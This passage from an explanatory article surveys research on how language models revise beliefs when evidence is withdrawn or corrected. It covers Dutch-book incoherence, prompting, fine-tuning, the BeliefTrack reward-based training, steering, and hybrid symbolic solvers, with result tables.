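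Probabilities can also be inconsistent with each other. If a model gives 60% to a share price rising and 45% to it not rising, someone can sell it a bet on each at those prices and profit whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) searched for them in stock forecasts. GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 questions about each of 100 combinations of a stock and a day. The guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2% of the stake and reached 1% in only six cases. The profit varied across the 15 models in the study. Rounding could account for at most 0.005%, so the incoherence is real, but it's much smaller than the errors in the diabetes test.

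### Prompts and fine-tuning

The easiest remedy is to tell the model how to revise. Park and colleagues tried this on five of their models, for example asking them to set the withdrawn evidence aside and keep the previous answer if the remaining evidence still supported it. When the models answered without written reasoning, this raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points in cases where the answer should stay the same. General advice to answer carefully raised it by 1.4 points, so the specific instruction added little beyond that.

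Fine-tuning the same five models helped far more. For each task, Park and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights on the correct answers after a withdrawal, using 500 examples, or 1,000 for the candidate task. On that task, Qwen3-14B went from 17.1% to 99.8% where the answer should stay, and remained at 100% where it should change. To see whether the models had learned a general procedure, Park and colleagues then gave the versions trained only on candidates the other three tasks. The table shows the average change in percentage points:

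| Test | Should stay: trained on this task | Should stay: trained on candidates | Should change: trained on this task | Should change: trained on candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | +36.1 | +6.0 | +2.3 | −3.6 |
| ProofWriter | +53.2 | +2.0 | +33.7 | +2.6 |
| bAbI | +31.5 | +5.8 | +44.7 | +5.1 |

Very little of the improvement carried over, and even the gains that did may be misleading. Gemma3-4B gained 23.4 points on the FOLIO cases where the answer should stay the same but lost 12.4 points on those where it should change, so it may just have become less likely to change its answer. The gains within FOLIO also call for some caution, because the 500 test cases are variations on only 24 original problems, with names changed, premises reordered or conclusions negated.

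Training one set of weights on all four tasks in turn improved performance across them, but the models forgot some earlier tasks unless later training repeated old examples. Such training is useful for an agent that will face a known range of problems, but someone must still anticipate each kind.

Narrow training can also make a model less coherent on other subjects. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly asked models the same questions, chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves. Models fine-tuned on a narrow task to produce some behavior for study often did, including on questions about AI safety and about themselves. Those models were trained differently from Park and colleagues' models, but anyone who fine-tunes a model to revise its beliefs better should check that it still gives stable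 answers on other subjects.

### Rewards for the right belief state

In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly rewarded models for belief revision, which Hase and colleagues say ordinary training on text doesn't teach. In their benchmark, BeliefTrack, a model gets a finite list of hypotheses and must report after each piece of evidence which are still possible. Its answer is much like the set of worlds that an agent's beliefs allow.

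In one of its two environments, the model diagnoses a circuit that has a battery, a switch and two resistors, R1 and R2. The fault may be a dead battery, an open switch, or an open or shorted resistor:

| Reading | Faults that fit all readings so far |
|---|---|
| Current flows in the main circuit | R1 open, R1 shorted, R2 open, R2 shorted |
| No current flows through R1 | R1 open, R2 shorted |
| There is a voltage across R1 | R1 open |

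Suppose a correction then shows that current does flow through R1. The only fault that fits all three readings is now an open R2, which the second reading had ruled out. A model that works only from its latest answer, "R1 open", can't find this fault. It has to go back to the readings and recompute, as a truth maintenance system does. In the other environment, the model sees triples of numbers, each marked as fitting or breaking a hidden rule, and lists the rules that remain possible.

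Xu and colleagues count three kinds of failure: changing an answer when further evidence is redundant, failing to find the right answer after a correction, and getting a problem wrong because of an irrelevant remark, such as an appeal to authority. A case counts as a failure if the model goes wrong in any of three attempts, so a model that errs in 20% of single attempts fails about 49% of cases. In a pilot on 135 rule problems with irrelevant remarks, GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 20.0%, DeepSeek-V3.2 31.9% and Qwen3.5-Plus 46.7%.

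The training used reinforcement learning on two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. The reward was the number of hypotheses in both the model's set and the correct set, divided by the number in either. If the correct set is "R1 open" and the model answers "R1 open or R2 shorted", it earns one half. These are the failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Test | No training | With a detailed prompt | Trained on rules | Trained on circuits |
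|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: redundant evidence | 47.0% | 49.0% | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Rules: correction | 60.0% | 69.0% | 8.0% | 34.0% |
| Rules: irrelevant remark | 83.7% | 81.4% | 18.6% | 41.9% |
| Circuits: redundant evidence | 43.2% | 47.4% | 20.0% | 12.1% |
| Circuits: correction | 62.7% | 63.5% | 21.4% | 15.9% |
| Circuits: irrelevant remark | 95.4% | 81.4% | 34.9% | 16.3% |

The prompt instructed the model to track the valid evidence, check every hypothesis against it and restore hypotheses after a correction. With this prompt, the model did slightly or clearly worse on four of the six tests. Training lowered every failure rate and barely changed scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics.

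Xu and colleagues report an average reduction of 70.9% across both models. The reduction averaged 86.5% on tests from the training environment and 55.2% on tests from the other one. This is much better transfer than Park and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the reward covers the whole set of surviving hypotheses, while a single right answer can come from a shortcut such as avoiding the candidate who lost priority. But the two BeliefTrack environments are also more alike than choosing a candidate and solving a logic problem, since both consist of eliminating hypotheses from a list.

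Training also made the models less sensitive to irrelevant remarks, although none of the training examples contained any. BeliefTrack defines in advance what counts as evidence and what counts as noise. In other settings, an expert's objection may be good evidence, and Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters too much could ignore legitimate corrections.

They also looked for the effect of training inside the model. They averaged the difference between the internal activations of the trained and untrained versions, then added it to the untrained model's activations while it answered. Failures fell by 46.1% on average, with a drop of about 73% in one environment and 19% in the other. This method, known as steering, needs a trained model to supply the difference, so it can't replace training. In another probe, an untrained model sometimes ranked a correct hypothesis first but left it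 out of its answer, so part of the problem lies in reporting a belief state rather than working it out.

Pal and colleagues tried steering on a different problem, getting models to stand by confident answers when challenged. On a set of graduate-level science questions, steering raised the rank correlation for Mistral Small from −0.47 to 0.46.

### Learning an operator or calling a program

BeliefTrack labels each correction and specifies which evidence it replaces. The model therefore never has to decide what to give up, which is the main decision in belief revision.

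The same kind of reward could cover that decision if someone chose an operator to supply the correct answers. For example, when the booking agent learns not-u with the rule fixed, Dalal's operator returns the worlds 100 and 010, so a model that returned only 100 would earn one half. The reward would also work for merging with the Hamming sum, which returns a set of worlds too. A model trained this way would also learn the operator's faults, such as the fact that Dalal's operator readily breaks an unprotected rule.

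*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) takes a similar approach with probabilities, for puzzles in which a model must uncover something hidden by asking questions. A small non-neural program keeps explicit beliefs about the hidden state, updates them after every answer and asks the question it estimates will be most informative. Llama-3.1-8B then learns from records of the program at work. Some records contain only the program's questions, and others also contain its beliefs at each step, so the model can learn how the program reached each decision. On the hidden-circuit puzzles, the best reported frontier model scored only 40%, and Llama-3.1-8B scored almost zero before this training.

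When a program can compute the answer, an agent may do better to call the program than to imitate it. The software that scored BeliefTrack computes the correct set of hypotheses for every sequence of evidence. A few lines of code could solve the candidate task perfectly by deleting the withdrawn priority and comparing the scores again. Park and colleagues suggest that external memory and symbolic reasoning could help, but they don't test this.

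A hybrid would still depend on the language model to translate each message into formulas correctly. For example, the model would have to translate "ignore what I said about A" as withdrawing a priority, not removing a candidate, a distinction the Gemma models got wrong. A useful experiment would run the solver once on the model's formulas and once on formulas written by hand, and compare both results with the model's own answers. The difference in accuracy between the two solver runs would show the effect of translation errors.
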